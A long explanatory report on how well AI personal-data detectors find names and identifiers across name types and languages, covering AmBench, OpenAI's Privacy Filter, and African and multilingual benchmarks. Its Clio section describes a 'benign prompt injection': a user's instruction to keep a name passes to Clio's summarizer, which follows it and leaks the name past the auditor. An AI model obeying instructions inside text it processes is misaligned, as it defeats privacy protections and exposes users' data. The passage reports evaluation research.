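The researchers also measured consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer for a name in all five texts. It is one minus the variance of the five yes-or-no results, so a name scores 1.0 if all five agree, 0.8 if one differs and 0.7 if two differ. A name also scores 1.0 if the model misses it in all five texts, which leaves its owner unprotected however the sentence is worded. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognized mineral-like names in only 3.2% of tests, so it must have missed at least 84% of those names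 in all five texts.

### People find the texts hard too

In a survey, 22 volunteers labelled 54% of AmBench names as people, compared with 79% of popular names and 40% of real places, companies and other things. The survey used names that the models had often got wrong, so it can't show whether people or models are better overall. But it does show that some of the texts contain few clues, since the volunteers labelled even popular names in the mineral texts as people only 55% of the time. After a later survey of more than 200 adults, the researchers again acknowledged that AmBench can be hard for humans.

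The researchers argue, though, that a human reader would be very unlikely to miss that Adomite is a name, even if they guessed the wrong kind. A cautious filter could therefore mask it without deciding what kind of name it is.

### What AmBench can't measure

AmBench groups names by what they resemble, not by origin, so its results don't show which cultures' names are most at risk. It uses only the Latin alphabet, so an Arabic or Hindi name can appear only in a romanized spelling. Some entries, such as Singapor and Rewters, might be clerical misspellings in old records.

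The comparison with popular US names also mixes two effects. Adomite looks like a mineral, but it is also much rarer than Mary or James, and a rare name that doesn't resemble a place, company or mineral might do badly too. Testing rare names like that in the same texts would separate the effects.

The researchers deliberately chose confusing names and ambiguous texts. Most people's names and messages aren't like that, so the size of the gap is not an estimate for any population. A Brazilian company, for example, can't conclude that a filter will miss a fifth of its customers.

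The results show that a model can recognize nearly every popular American name in these texts and still miss many unfamiliar ones. This plausibly hurts some naming cultures more than others, because a name from a language that is rare in a model's training text is more likely to look like a misspelling of something familiar. AmBench doesn't test this directly.

### The Clio leakage test

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of privacy protection:

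1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private information.
2. Clio groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private information.
4. A model acting as an auditor reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

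Anthropic's own check of 5,000 conversations found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The check used the same kind of automated auditor, which was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples. Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio in 15 languages, but only on sorting conversations into the right topics, which it did 93% to 95% of the time. They don't break down the privacy results by language.

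They acknowledge that personal data could survive several layers if the layers fail in the same way. AmBench's names are a good test of this, because if a summarizer and an auditor both misclassify the name Adomite as a mineral, neither will remove it.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* used Clio's published prompts, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the summarizer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the auditor. The researchers compared texts with and without an added user instruction. For example, someone who wants help rephrasing the Adomite passage might ask the chatbot to keep "Adomite" even if it looks like a typo. The instruction is meant for the chatbot, but Clio's summarizer also receives it and may follow it. The researchers call this benign prompt injection because the user isn't trying to attack anything.

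The table shows how often the name appeared in the summary.

| Type of name | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Country-like | 7.24% | 29.75% |
| Company-like | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| Syndrome-like | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Mineral-like | 11.31% | 35.42% |
| Bacterium-like | 1.03% | 24.93% |
| Average of the five | 3.92% | 18.20% |
| Popular US names | 7.60% | 7.58% |

The average leak rate rose more than fourfold, while the rate for popular names didn't change. But without the instruction, popular names leaked about twice as often as AmBench names. Most of those leaks involved names that are also places or organizations, such as Austin and Virginia. So this test shows that an instruction to the chatbot can undo Clio's protection for some unusual names, but not that Clio protects unusual names worse in general. Perhaps the summarizer follows such an instruction only when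 the word isn't clearly a person's name.

The auditor was also less reliable with AmBench names. It scores text from 1 to 5, and Anthropic considers 3 or higher acceptable. With the instruction present, text with popular names scored 1.36 on average, a clear warning, but text with mineral-like names scored 3.35. Across the five AmBench name types, adding the instruction failed to lower the score in about 10% of cases, compared with 0.6% for popular names.

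These leak rates are for single summaries of short, invented messages. In ordinary use, an Anthropic analyst sees a name only if it also remains after the grouping and the group description, so the share of such names that analysts see should be far below 18%. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final audit. Only a small number of authorized staff can see those results, which Anthropic can link to individual accounts anyway.

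The test also can't show how often real users write such instructions, though people whose names spellcheckers repeatedly change have more reason than others to write them.

The researchers tried two revised prompts to make detection more reliable. The prompts improved recall on people's names, but much less on a separate set of 4,408 Reddit usernames made of ordinary words, such as "panda-with-a-hug". The better prompt raised GPT-5-mini's recall on these usernames from 37% to 65% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 20% to 29%. The two models' recall reached 93% and 88% on the usernames with the most comments on Reddit.

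Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the Clio test. According to its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio automatically anonymizes information and omits private details. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, so it may no longer use the two models from the test. Clio's prompts are public, so outside researchers could repeat the test with newer models.

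## OpenAI's Privacy Filter outside English

The name audits and AmBench used names in the Latin alphabet, almost always in English text, so they can't show how a detector handles a message in Arabic or Hindi. OpenAI has published mostly good results for its Privacy Filter in 19 languages. An outside researcher then tested it in 14 languages and got much worse results, some close to zero.

The filter could end up handling a lot of people's data. Anyone can download it and use it commercially for free, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. Amazon has offered it to cloud customers since July 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026).

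### From token scores to spans

OpenAI started with a small language model that predicts the next token from the text before it. The company changed the model so that each token's scores also depend on the text after it, then trained it on public and synthetic texts with labelled personal data. A GPT-5 model added labels where the public texts lacked them.

After the filter scores each token for 33 possible labels, a decoder joins the tokens into spans. It picks the sequence of labels with the highest total score, which is the sum of the token scores and a bonus or penalty for each step from one label to the next.

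Operators can change six of these bonuses and penalties. They control how readily the filter stays in unmarked text, starts a span, continues it, ends it, or goes straight from one span to another. Suppose the name in "Pushpa called" scores 2.0 as unmarked text and 1.5 as a one-token personal name, so the filter leaves it visible. If the operator adds a bonus of 1.0 for starting a span, the personal-name score rises to 2.5 and the filter masks the name. The bonus raises recall but lowers precision, because it also masks some ordinary words with similarly close scores.

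Operators can't change what the filter treats as private without training it further. Six of its eight categories, all but account numbers and secrets, cover only the details of private people. In its announcement, OpenAI said the filter should preserve public information and mask information about private individuals. A detector that follows this policy should leave some names visible, which makes it hard to score on a test that counts every name.

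### OpenAI's results by language

OpenAI's main benchmark for the filter, PII-Masking-300k, consists of synthetic texts in six European languages, with about 8,000 test examples in each. Recall was nearly the same in French (0.969), Spanish (0.968), English and German (both 0.965) and Italian (0.959), but lower in Dutch (0.937).

These figures are lower than the overall recall of 0.98 that OpenAI advertises, probably because they are based on whole spans and the advertised figure is based on tokens. The six languages' F1 scores average 0.926, the same as the filter's overall F1 when OpenAI counts spans.

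OpenAI had its GPT models write about 950 texts in each of 13 more languages, in roughly the same format. The synthetic part of the filter's training data contained little or no text in some of these languages. Another test used simple sentences in which a clue precedes the item, such as "This is my home landline number:" followed by the number. It had about 1,190 examples per language and included English.

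| Language | Recall, 13-language set | Precision, 13-language set | Recall, clue first | Precision, clue first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.956 | 0.962 |
| Portuguese | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.760 | 0.890 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.926 |
| Indonesian | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.718 | 0.801 |
| Russian | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.914 |
| Hindi | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.790 | 0.887 |
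| Korean | 0.887 | 0.903 | 0.821 | 0.651 |
| Turkish | 0.883 | 0.852 | 0.715 | 0.824 |
| Urdu | 0.877 | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.829 |
| Bengali | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.741 | 0.831 |
| Japanese | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.758 | 0.900 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.719 | 0.860 |
| Western Punjabi | 0.853 | 0.847 | – | – |
| Hausa | 0.801 | 0.720 | – | – |

The filter scored 16 points higher in English (0.965) than in Hausa (0.801), but the English score comes from a different set of texts, which may be easier. The clue-first test is a better comparison because it includes English, and the gaps there are larger. The filter missed 4.4% of the items in English and 28.1% in Arabic.

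A language's alphabet doesn't explain its ranking. Turkish and Indonesian, both written in Latin letters, had the lowest recall in the clue-first test, just below Arabic. Hausa, also usually written in Latin letters, came last in the 13-language set. Korean had the highest recall after English in the clue-first test, but about a third of what the filter marked in Korean was wrong.

All these figures combine the eight categories, and OpenAI doesn't report recall on names by language. The combined figures could hide poor recall on names, which differ more between Arabic and English messages than email addresses do. Suppose the items in the Arabic texts were spread evenly over the eight categories and the filter found 90% of everything except names. Its overall recall of 0.856 would then mean it found only 55% of the names (8 × 0.856 − 7 × 0.90 = 0.548). The weak category could equally be physical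 addresses, which the filter often missed even in English.

OpenAI warns about uncommon names and regional naming conventions. Its closest test of this used 24 examples with unusually short names, such as "J. Lin", and the filter's recall was 0.958. OpenAI recommends that organizations doing medical, legal, financial or government work test the filter on their own text and keep human reviewers. It also says the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity or legal compliance.

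### Two scores for the same English test

The OpenAI model card has a second table for what appears to be the same English clue-first test. The description and the number of examples (1,181) match, but recall in this table is 0.863 instead of 0.956.

The lower figure fits the results by category. The filter found 99.4% of names, 70.8% of secrets and 41.4% of addresses, and the eight categories average 0.859. The higher figure might come from a more lenient scoring rule, a different version of the filter or a mistake. OpenAI updated the card in August 2026 but left both figures unchanged.

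| English recall used | English miss rate | Gap to Arabic (0.719) | Gap to Korean (0.821) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.956 | 4.4% | 23.7 points | 13.5 points |
| 0.863 | 13.7% | 14.4 points | 4.2 points |

The filter misses personal data more than six times as often in Arabic as in English using the first figure, and about twice as often using the second. Which comparison is right depends on the source of the discrepancy. If OpenAI scored every language in the larger table leniently, 0.956 is the correct English figure to use there. If only the English row is off, the smaller gap is correct. English scores highest either way, but its lead over Korean is either 4 or 13 points, a difference that matters to a company deciding whether the filter is good enough for its Korean customers.

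### Uppala's test on names

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 datasets without training it further. Twelve of them, one per language, come from MultiCoNER, a collection of mostly encyclopedic text with labelled names of people, places and other things. Uppala used only the names of people and counted a name as found if the filter marked exactly the right characters.

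The table shows the results next to OpenAI's recall for the same languages. It also shows how many tokens the filter uses per word, which Uppala measured for six of the languages.

| Language | F1 on names (Uppala) | Tokens per word (Uppala) | Recall on all personal data (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.397 | 1.40 | 0.965 |
| German | 0.318 | – | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 0.268 | 1.94 | 0.889 |
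| French | 0.252 | – | 0.969 |
| Swedish | 0.201 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.20 | – | 0.968 |
| Bengali | 0.198 | 2.42 | 0.875 |
| Chinese | 0.138 | 1.46 | 0.921 |
| Portuguese | 0.07 | – | 0.931 |
| Italian | 0.05 | – | 0.959 |
| Farsi | 0.038 | 1.65 | – |
| Ukrainian | 0.027 | 2.16 | – |

Uppala groups these results by script. The seven languages in the Latin alphabet average 0.212, more than five times the score for Farsi (Arabic script) and about eight times the score for Ukrainian (Cyrillic). Uppala concludes that the filter degrades severely in non-Latin scripts and advises against using it for text in those scripts.

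The results for individual languages don't support such a broad conclusion. Each non-Latin script is represented by a single language, so a problem with Ukrainian would look the same as a problem with Cyrillic. Hindi did better than five of the seven Latin-alphabet languages. Italian and Portuguese use the same alphabet as English but scored close to Farsi, so something other than script must be lowering their scores, and it could be affecting Farsi and Ukrainian as well.

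### Does splitting words into more tokens cause the failures?

Tokenizers usually split words into more tokens in other languages than in English. A common English name may be one token, while a name in another script may take four. The filter must label all four correctly to mark the name exactly. If it labels each token correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it marks a one-token name exactly 95% of the time but a four-token name only 81% of the time. More splitting also means that fewer words fit into the 257 tokens of text that each layer of the filter can use. That is about 184 English words but only 106 Bengali ones.

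Uppala tested this explanation by counting tokens per word in 500 texts for each script. If splitting were the main cause, the languages with the most tokens per word should have the lowest scores. Ukrainian fits this pattern, with 2.16 tokens per word and the lowest score. But Farsi has only 1.65, not far above English, and scores almost as low. Hindi has more tokens per word than Farsi and scores seven times higher. Bengali has the most tokens per word and still scores higher than Chinese, which has almost as few as English. The correlation between tokens per word and F1 is about −0.3, which means very little with only six languages.

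The test counts the tokens in all words, but names may be split more than ordinary words. The Chinese figure also depends on where the benchmark divides the text into words, since Chinese doesn't use spaces. A better test would compare names that take one token with names that take several, within the same language. Splitting may still do some harm, but it can't account for the pattern in the table.

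Uppala thinks the most plausible remaining cause is the amount of training text in each language, though OpenAI hasn't published those amounts. This could explain Farsi and Ukrainian, but it doesn't explain Italian well. The filter found 95.9% of the personal data in OpenAI's Italian texts, so it must handle the language reasonably well.

### Why the results disagree

The two tests differ most clearly on Italian, where the filter had a recall of 0.959 in one and an F1 of 0.05 in the other. The results are compatible because the tests measured different things in different texts.

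Part of the difference comes from comparing recall with F1, which also counts false marks. In English, though, comparing recall alone makes the contrast starker. On Uppala's encyclopedic text, the filter's precision was 0.677 but its recall was only 0.281, so it left nearly three quarters of the names unmarked. Uppala reports only F1 for the other languages in that test, so a score of 0.05 could mean that the filter missed almost every Italian name, marked far too many other words, or put the boundaries in the wrong place. If it masked "Signora Rossi" where the benchmark labels only "Rossi", exact scoring would count one miss and one false mark, even though the name wouldn't leak. Vats and colleagues found in their REDACT test that exact scoring can make a large difference to this filter's results.

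The kind of text matters even more. Uppala also tested the filter on synthetic customer-service messages in six languages, again with exact scoring. F1 was 0.645 in Spanish, 0.620 in French, 0.608 in Dutch, 0.601 in German, 0.596 in English and 0.534 in Danish. English therefore has no advantage over Spanish or French in the kind of text OpenAI designed the filter for. On PII-Masking-300k, the benchmark both used, Uppala got an F1 of 0.855 and OpenAI got 0.926, which is fairly close given that OpenAI had cleaned up some of the labels.

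However, OpenAI's 13-language test set may be too easy. GPT models wrote it, and the filter's training data also included synthetic text. OpenAI says it didn't train the filter on texts made in the same way, but real messages contain misspellings, slang and half-finished sentences that a GPT model is unlikely to write unless asked.

The people named in an encyclopedia are mostly public figures, whose names OpenAI wants the filter to leave visible. If the filter leaves Marie Curie's name visible in a sentence about radium, the benchmark counts a miss. OpenAI (2025) said that an earlier version of the filter could tell a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. Uppala argues that the comparison is fair because the benchmark's label for people corresponds to the filter's label for private people. This is the weakest step in the paper, because the benchmark's label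 also covers public figures.

This probably explains much of the low English score, but not why the Ukrainian score is so much lower. Encyclopedic text mentions many public figures in every language. If anything, a model trained on little Ukrainian should recognize fewer Ukrainian public figures and mask more of their names.

Disagreement over what to mark extends beyond famous people. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled another benchmark from the makers of PII-Masking-300k using a single set of written definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, they removed between 59% and 86% of the labels, mostly because nothing in the text showed what the number was. One sentence reminded someone to bring their "YV9022888", which the original benchmark labelled as a passport number. A filter that didn't mark that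 string would lose recall on the original benchmark, perhaps unfairly.

The best test would use real people's messages, labelled by humans, in languages such as Arabic and Ukrainian. Uppala says no large dataset of personal data exists for Arabic and Cyrillic text. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, comes closer with 1,283 human-labelled passages in English, German, Spanish, French, Arabic, Portuguese and Chinese. Graehl tested five variants of Privacy Filter, and the best was a version that another organization had trained further on multilingual data. Its F1 was 0.37, compared with 0.61 for Microsoft's Presidio and 0.88 for Graehl's own detector. A match had to cover only 80% of the correct text, so small boundary errors can't explain the low score.

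That is a poor result, but it doesn't settle the question either, because Graehl combined the seven languages and the score can't show a gap between English and Arabic. The filter also lost points for types of items it has no label for. In Uppala's tests, the filter beat Presidio on every personal-data set where both ran, so even the ranking of the two products depends on what testers count.

The only results by language for Farsi and Ukrainian come from a test in which Italian and Portuguese also score near zero. OpenAI reports much better results for related cases, with a recall of 0.877 for Urdu, which shares a script with Farsi, and 0.890 for Russian. This evidence isn't enough to conclude that the filter works for a company's Ukrainian customers, or that it finds only 3% of their names.

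### Names left in police reports

Real documents are hard for the filter even in English. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision without seeing names or other explicit signs of race in the police report. Walia and colleagues compared their own redaction tool with several others on 1,067 American police reports with narratives of at least 250 words, excluding reports in which a public agency had already blacked out details. The table shows how many narratives still contained at least one name after redaction.

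| Tool | Narratives with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| Walia and colleagues' tool, using GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

The 66.6% failure rate is the share of narratives in which at least one name remains, even if the filter masked dozens of others, not the share of names it missed. If a narrative mentions names 20 times and each detection is independent, a recall of about 0.95 would produce this failure rate, as would a recall of 0.98 with 50 mentions. Walia and colleagues don't report how many mentions a typical narrative contains, so the filter's recall per name is unknown. It could be lower than these figures, because repeated misses of the same name probably cluster in the same reports.

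The rate per report is still the right measure for a prosecutor who is supposed to read the report without learning anyone's race, because one visible name may be enough to reveal it. To match the 2.1% that the researchers' own tool achieved, a filter would need a recall of about 0.999 on narratives with 20 mentions.

The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' tool. They had improved its instructions by studying its mistakes on the same reports, and they acknowledge that this may have raised its score. An AI model, GPT-5.5, checked the redacted texts for leftover names and was instructed to flag every nickname, social media handle and police officer's name. Privacy Filter might leave some officers' names visible by design because it treats them as public officials. Humans labelled a sample of 103 reports to correct for the checker's errors, but they apparently labelled only the originals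 and the researchers' redactions, not the filter's.

Walia and colleagues didn't compare the misses by race, either for the filter or for their own tool, so we can't tell from their results whether Latisha's name stays in a report more often than Emily's. The comparison looks feasible, since they had already extracted the arrested person's recorded race from 1,445 reports for another part of the study. It would be worth making, because a tool that mainly left one group's distinctive names visible would undermine the purpose of the law even if most reports passed.

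### Beating the filter with a hundred examples

A company can improve weak results in a language by training a detector on its own examples. Uppala tried this with XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller multilingual model, on the synthetic customer-service messages. The table compares its F1 with that of the Privacy Filter without this training.

| Language | Privacy Filter, no extra training | XLM-RoBERTa, 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
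|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.620 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| German | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Spanish | 0.645 | 0.760 | 0.849 | 0.863 |

A hundred examples were enough in all three languages. In English, the older model needed up to 500 examples on two other datasets and about 1,000 on medical questions. This doesn't show that English is harder, because the English tests used different texts, and on one of them the filter started from a much higher F1 of 0.855.

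The comparison somewhat favored XLM-RoBERTa. Uppala gave it credit for any overlap with the right span but required an exact match from the filter, as Graehl also notes. XLM-RoBERTa was also trained on the same dataset used for the test, so it could learn that dataset's conventions for what to label and where a span ends. And it only had to mark text as personal or not, without naming the category. With stricter scoring, XLM-RoBERTa might need more than 100 examples to overtake the filter, though its lead at 500 is large.

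The filter can learn from examples too. On SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions, OpenAI raised the filter's F1 from 0.545 to 0.879 by fine-tuning it on 1% of the training examples, and to 0.962 with 10%. Much of that gain must come from learning the dataset's labeling rules, since SPY labels only the details of the person asking the question. Uppala didn't fine-tune the filter, so a company with 100 French examples still doesn't know which of the two models to fine-tune.

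Uppala also didn't run the experiment in any language with a non-Latin script, and those are the languages for which the paper advises against using the filter. Labelled examples for such languages have become cheap. Graehl had language models label almost 50,000 extra training texts in a project covering 35 languages and puts the cost at about $53 at current prices. The models' labels didn't fully replace human ones, though. In an earlier experiment, adding existing human-labelled collections to the training data raised the detector's F1 on human-labelled tests by ten points.

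## Finding names and identifiers in African, Asian and European languages

To test a detector in a language, researchers need texts with the names already marked. Until recently, most African languages had few or no such texts. Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages, has produced them from news articles since 2021. Two later company projects also cover identifiers such as phone numbers and ID numbers, but mostly in European and Asian languages.

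### Labelled news in twenty African languages

In *MasakhaNER*, Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) marked people, places, organizations and dates in local news in ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. Volunteers who spoke the languages did the marking, and all of them are co-authors of the paper. One example sentence, about the Emir of Kano and a man named Zhang, shows the spelling differences a detector has to handle. "Zhang" is spelled the same in all nine languages that use the Latin alphabet, but "Kano" has accents in Wolof and Yorùbá, and the ten languages spell "Nigeria" in six different ways.

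Amharic has its own script, which has no capital letters. The original training data for the multilingual model mBERT included no text in that script, and the model's F1 on Amharic was zero even after the researchers trained it on their labelled sentences. XLM-R, a similar model whose original training data included Amharic text, scored 0.71.

*MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) presents a second collection, which covers 20 languages with roughly 4,800 to 11,000 sentences each. This time the project paid its annotators, three native speakers per language, who labelled about 200 sentences an hour. The team couldn't find enough original news in 11 languages, so it used articles translated from English and French for those. More than half the names in the collection are African.

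### Which language a detector learns from

Cross-lingual transfer means training a detector on labelled text in one language and using it on another. English is the usual training language because it has so much labelled text, but it was a poor choice for most of these languages.

In the 2021 study, a detector trained on over 14,000 English news sentences averaged an F1 of 0.37 across six African languages. A detector trained on about 1,900 Hausa sentences averaged 0.53, and one trained on Swahili averaged 0.52. For people's names alone, the scores were 0.36 for the detector trained on English, 0.53 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili.

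Hausa belongs to a different language family from all six of those languages, so shared ancestry can't explain its success. Adelani and colleagues found that transfer worked better between languages whose speakers live closer together. News from one region tends to mention the same politicians and cities.

The 2022 study compared 42 training languages and tested 20 African languages. The table shows F1 scores for finding names of people, places and organizations in six of those 20.

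| Language tested | Trained on English | Trained on the best other language | Trained on the language itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 0.245 | 0.837 (isiZulu) | 0.908 |
| chiShona | 0.371 | 0.775 (isiZulu) | 0.960 |
| isiZulu | 0.447 | 0.821 (isiXhosa) | 0.886 |
| Wolof | 0.448 | 0.620 (Fon) | 0.852 |
| Yorùbá | 0.404 | 0.503 (Hausa) | 0.883 |
| Swahili | 0.879 | 0.887 (German) | 0.946 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.569 | 0.713 | 0.873 |

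The first three languages put the capital letter of a name after a prefix, as in "isiXhosa". A detector trained on English learns that names start with a capital, which probably explains much of its failure on isiXhosa. Training text in isiZulu contains many examples of the prefix pattern. Swahili doesn't have this pattern, and a detector trained on English works nearly as well on it as one trained on any other language.

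Choosing the best training language raised the average score by 14 points, but the researchers knew which one was best only because they had labelled test data in every language. They also had a program predict the best language from clues such as distance and shared names. Its first choices gave an average score of 0.642, achieving about half of the possible gain.

A company could instead pay someone to label text in the language it needs. Adelani and colleagues found that 500 labelled sentences, which take about two and a half hours to label, were usually enough to train a detector about as good as one trained on the best other language. With only 100 sentences, the average F1 was below 0.50.

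These scores come from 2021 and 2022 models, but the choice of training languages still matters. Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, trained a newer model on three collections and tested it in eight languages. English-only training gave an average F1 of 0.529, a collection in 12 European languages gave 0.612, and one in 91 languages gave 0.575. The 91-language collection was the best for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese but slightly worse for languages in the Latin alphabet. The collections also differ in how they were made, but better labels alone should have helped every script.

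The best threshold also differed between scripts. F1 peaked at a threshold of 0.45 to 0.60 for languages in the Latin alphabet, but at only 0.25 to 0.30 for Chinese and Japanese. A company that sets its threshold on English messages will therefore miss Chinese and Japanese names that the detector scored fairly high. Golde and colleagues used one threshold for all languages because setting one for each requires labelled text in each.

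### Language models on the same kind of test

Large language models did much worse than small trained detectors on the African news data, though they can look for names without labelled examples, which might make the choice of training language irrelevant. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark since updated with newer models, reports an average F1 of 0.407 for GPT-4o and 0.418 for Gemini 1.5 Pro across 20 languages. Google's smaller, free Gemma 2 27B reached 0.508. A small model trained on the labelled news scored 0.846.

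Some of this gap probably comes from the required answer format. The models had to return the names as text with a special separator, and their scores vary erratically in ways that knowledge of African names can't explain. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.144, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 0.403. Adding five worked examples to the instructions raised GPT-4o's score to 0.450 but lowered Gemma 2 27B's to 0.145.

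Newer models have also struggled in European and Asian languages. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same guidelines as human annotators. Claude did best, with an average F1 of 0.497 against a human's labels, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.741. These averages include places and organizations, on which human annotators often disagree. In Korean, for instance, human agreement was 0.945 on people and 0.443 on organizations. The models may well score higher on people's names alone.

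For India, *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* (2026) found that small trained detectors beat every generative model in ten of the eleven languages tested, with an F1 of 0.675 in Hindi. The strongest generative model, Gemma-2-2B, averaged 0.427, but it is very small by current standards. None of these three studies tested the best models of late 2026, so trained detectors may now have a smaller lead or none.

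### From news to film dialogue

News articles are also much tidier than messages to a chatbot. In *YoNER*, Falola, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained Yorùbá detectors on the news sentences from MasakhaNER 2.0 and tested them on other kinds of text. The best detector's F1 was 0.88 on news, 0.78 on Wikipedia, 0.59 on blogs and forum posts, and 0.51 on film dialogue.

Training that included 200 labelled sentences from each new kind of text raised the score on blogs to 0.76, but the score on film dialogue reached only 0.54, and 0.50 for people's names. Dialogue is also hard for people. The three native speakers often disagreed about exactly which words formed a name, and their agreement was 0.30 on films, compared with 0.61 on radio broadcasts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

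Film dialogue is probably closer to chat than news reports are. A model that scores 0.88 on a news benchmark could do much worse on a company's Yorùbá customer service chats.

### Fifty-one kinds of personal data in 25 languages

Developers sometimes advertise a detector as multilingual but compare it with its rivals in English. *GLiNER2-PII* describes a model trained on synthetic texts in several languages, but its main result is that the model beat its rivals on SPY, an English benchmark. REDACT, which Vats and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow released in June 2026, tests detection in 25 languages. Its records cover nine scripts and have labels for 51 kinds of personal data, from passport numbers to trade union membership.

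A language model wrote the records. The researchers varied nine properties, including the language, subject, length and format, which could be an email, a chat transcript or a log entry. Covering every combination would have taken more than ten million records, so they made sure that every pair of values, such as Thai and chat transcript, appears together at least once. This exposes a detector to a wide range of conditions, but a handful of Thai chats is too few to measure how well it handles Thai chats in general.

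The table shows the five detectors' results on a sample of the records, with lenient scoring (any overlap counts) and exact scoring. The last column shows recall on the most sensitive data, such as religion, health, ethnicity, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | Lenient F1 | Exact F1 | Average F1 over the 51 types | Recall, most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.07 |
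| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.77 |

On REDACT, the large language models outperform the small detectors, the reverse of the result on African news. This is probably because the small detectors in the news tests had been trained on thousands of labelled sentences from the same collection. No detector was trained on REDACT's own data, which is the usual situation for a company that buys a filter and uses it as is.

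Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the most sensitive. A pattern can match a passport number but not a religion. Presidio found 2% of shortened items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an ID number, while Claude found 84%. Presidio needs a separate name detector and separate patterns for each language, so its results depend on how the operator sets it up, and a company that has adapted it carefully could do better.

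The other four detectors did best on the most sensitive data. Vats and colleagues advise caution about this result, since generated text may state someone's religion or illness more plainly than a real person would. Much of the Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 comes from its broad label for account and ID numbers, and it still had difficulty detecting religion.

The detectors rank in nearly the same order in every language. In all 25, the two large language models lead and Presidio is last, while GLiNER and the Privacy Filter swap places in a few. This consistency helps a buyer choose between products, but a detector can rank first in every language and still protect Thai speakers much less well than English speakers.

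REDACT can't measure such a gap precisely, because it used only 40 records per language, or roughly 960 items at about 24 per record. If a detector finds 60% of them and each detection is independent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But a detector tends to find or miss items in the same record together. If it always found either all or none of a record's items, the margin would be about 15 points, as large as many of the gaps worth detecting. Each type of data has only about 19 items per language on average, far too few to compare Hindi ID numbers with Swedish ones.

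It also isn't clear how well the results apply to real messages, because the researchers haven't yet checked whether the detectors rank the same way on them. Claude Opus 4.6 helped the annotators list the 4,127 forms that the personal data could take, which may have given the related model Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small advantage. The labels seem good. Two people checked 510 of them and agreed with the recorded type 99% of the time.

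### Checksums, calendars and parts of names

Many ID and card numbers contain a checksum, one or two digits that a computer can calculate from the others to catch typing errors. Credit cards use the Luhn method, which doubles every second digit, starting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any two-digit result. The number is valid if the digits then add up to a multiple of ten. In the number 2741, the 4 becomes 8 and the 2 becomes 4, so the total is 4 + 7 + 8 + 1 = 20 and the number is valid. Changing any single digit would make it invalid.

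A detector can use checksums to avoid false marks. About 90% of random numbers fail the Luhn check, so the detector can discard most order numbers that happen to be as long as a card number. But on a benchmark full of random digits, it would lose points for rejecting "card numbers" that no bank could have issued. Vats and colleagues therefore required REDACT's numbers to satisfy the real rules for cards, international bank accounts and each country's national IDs. They gave these rules to the language model as instructions, and none of their six main quality checks covers checksums, so some of the numbers may still be wrong.

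REDACT also includes dates of birth in seven non-Gregorian calendars. The year 1990 is 2533 in the Thai calendar and Heisei 2 in the Japanese one. A filter that accepts only birth years between 1900 and 2026 would leave both visible. The published results don't separate these dates from the rest, so they don't show which detectors miss them.

The benchmark failed one of the six quality checks, which covered splitting full names into parts. All five detectors scored poorly on these parts, possibly in part because the benchmark's labels were unreliable for patronymics, compound surnames and names in an unusual order. A detector with one label for all names could also lose points on the parts even if it hid the whole name, depending on how the researchers matched its labels to theirs.

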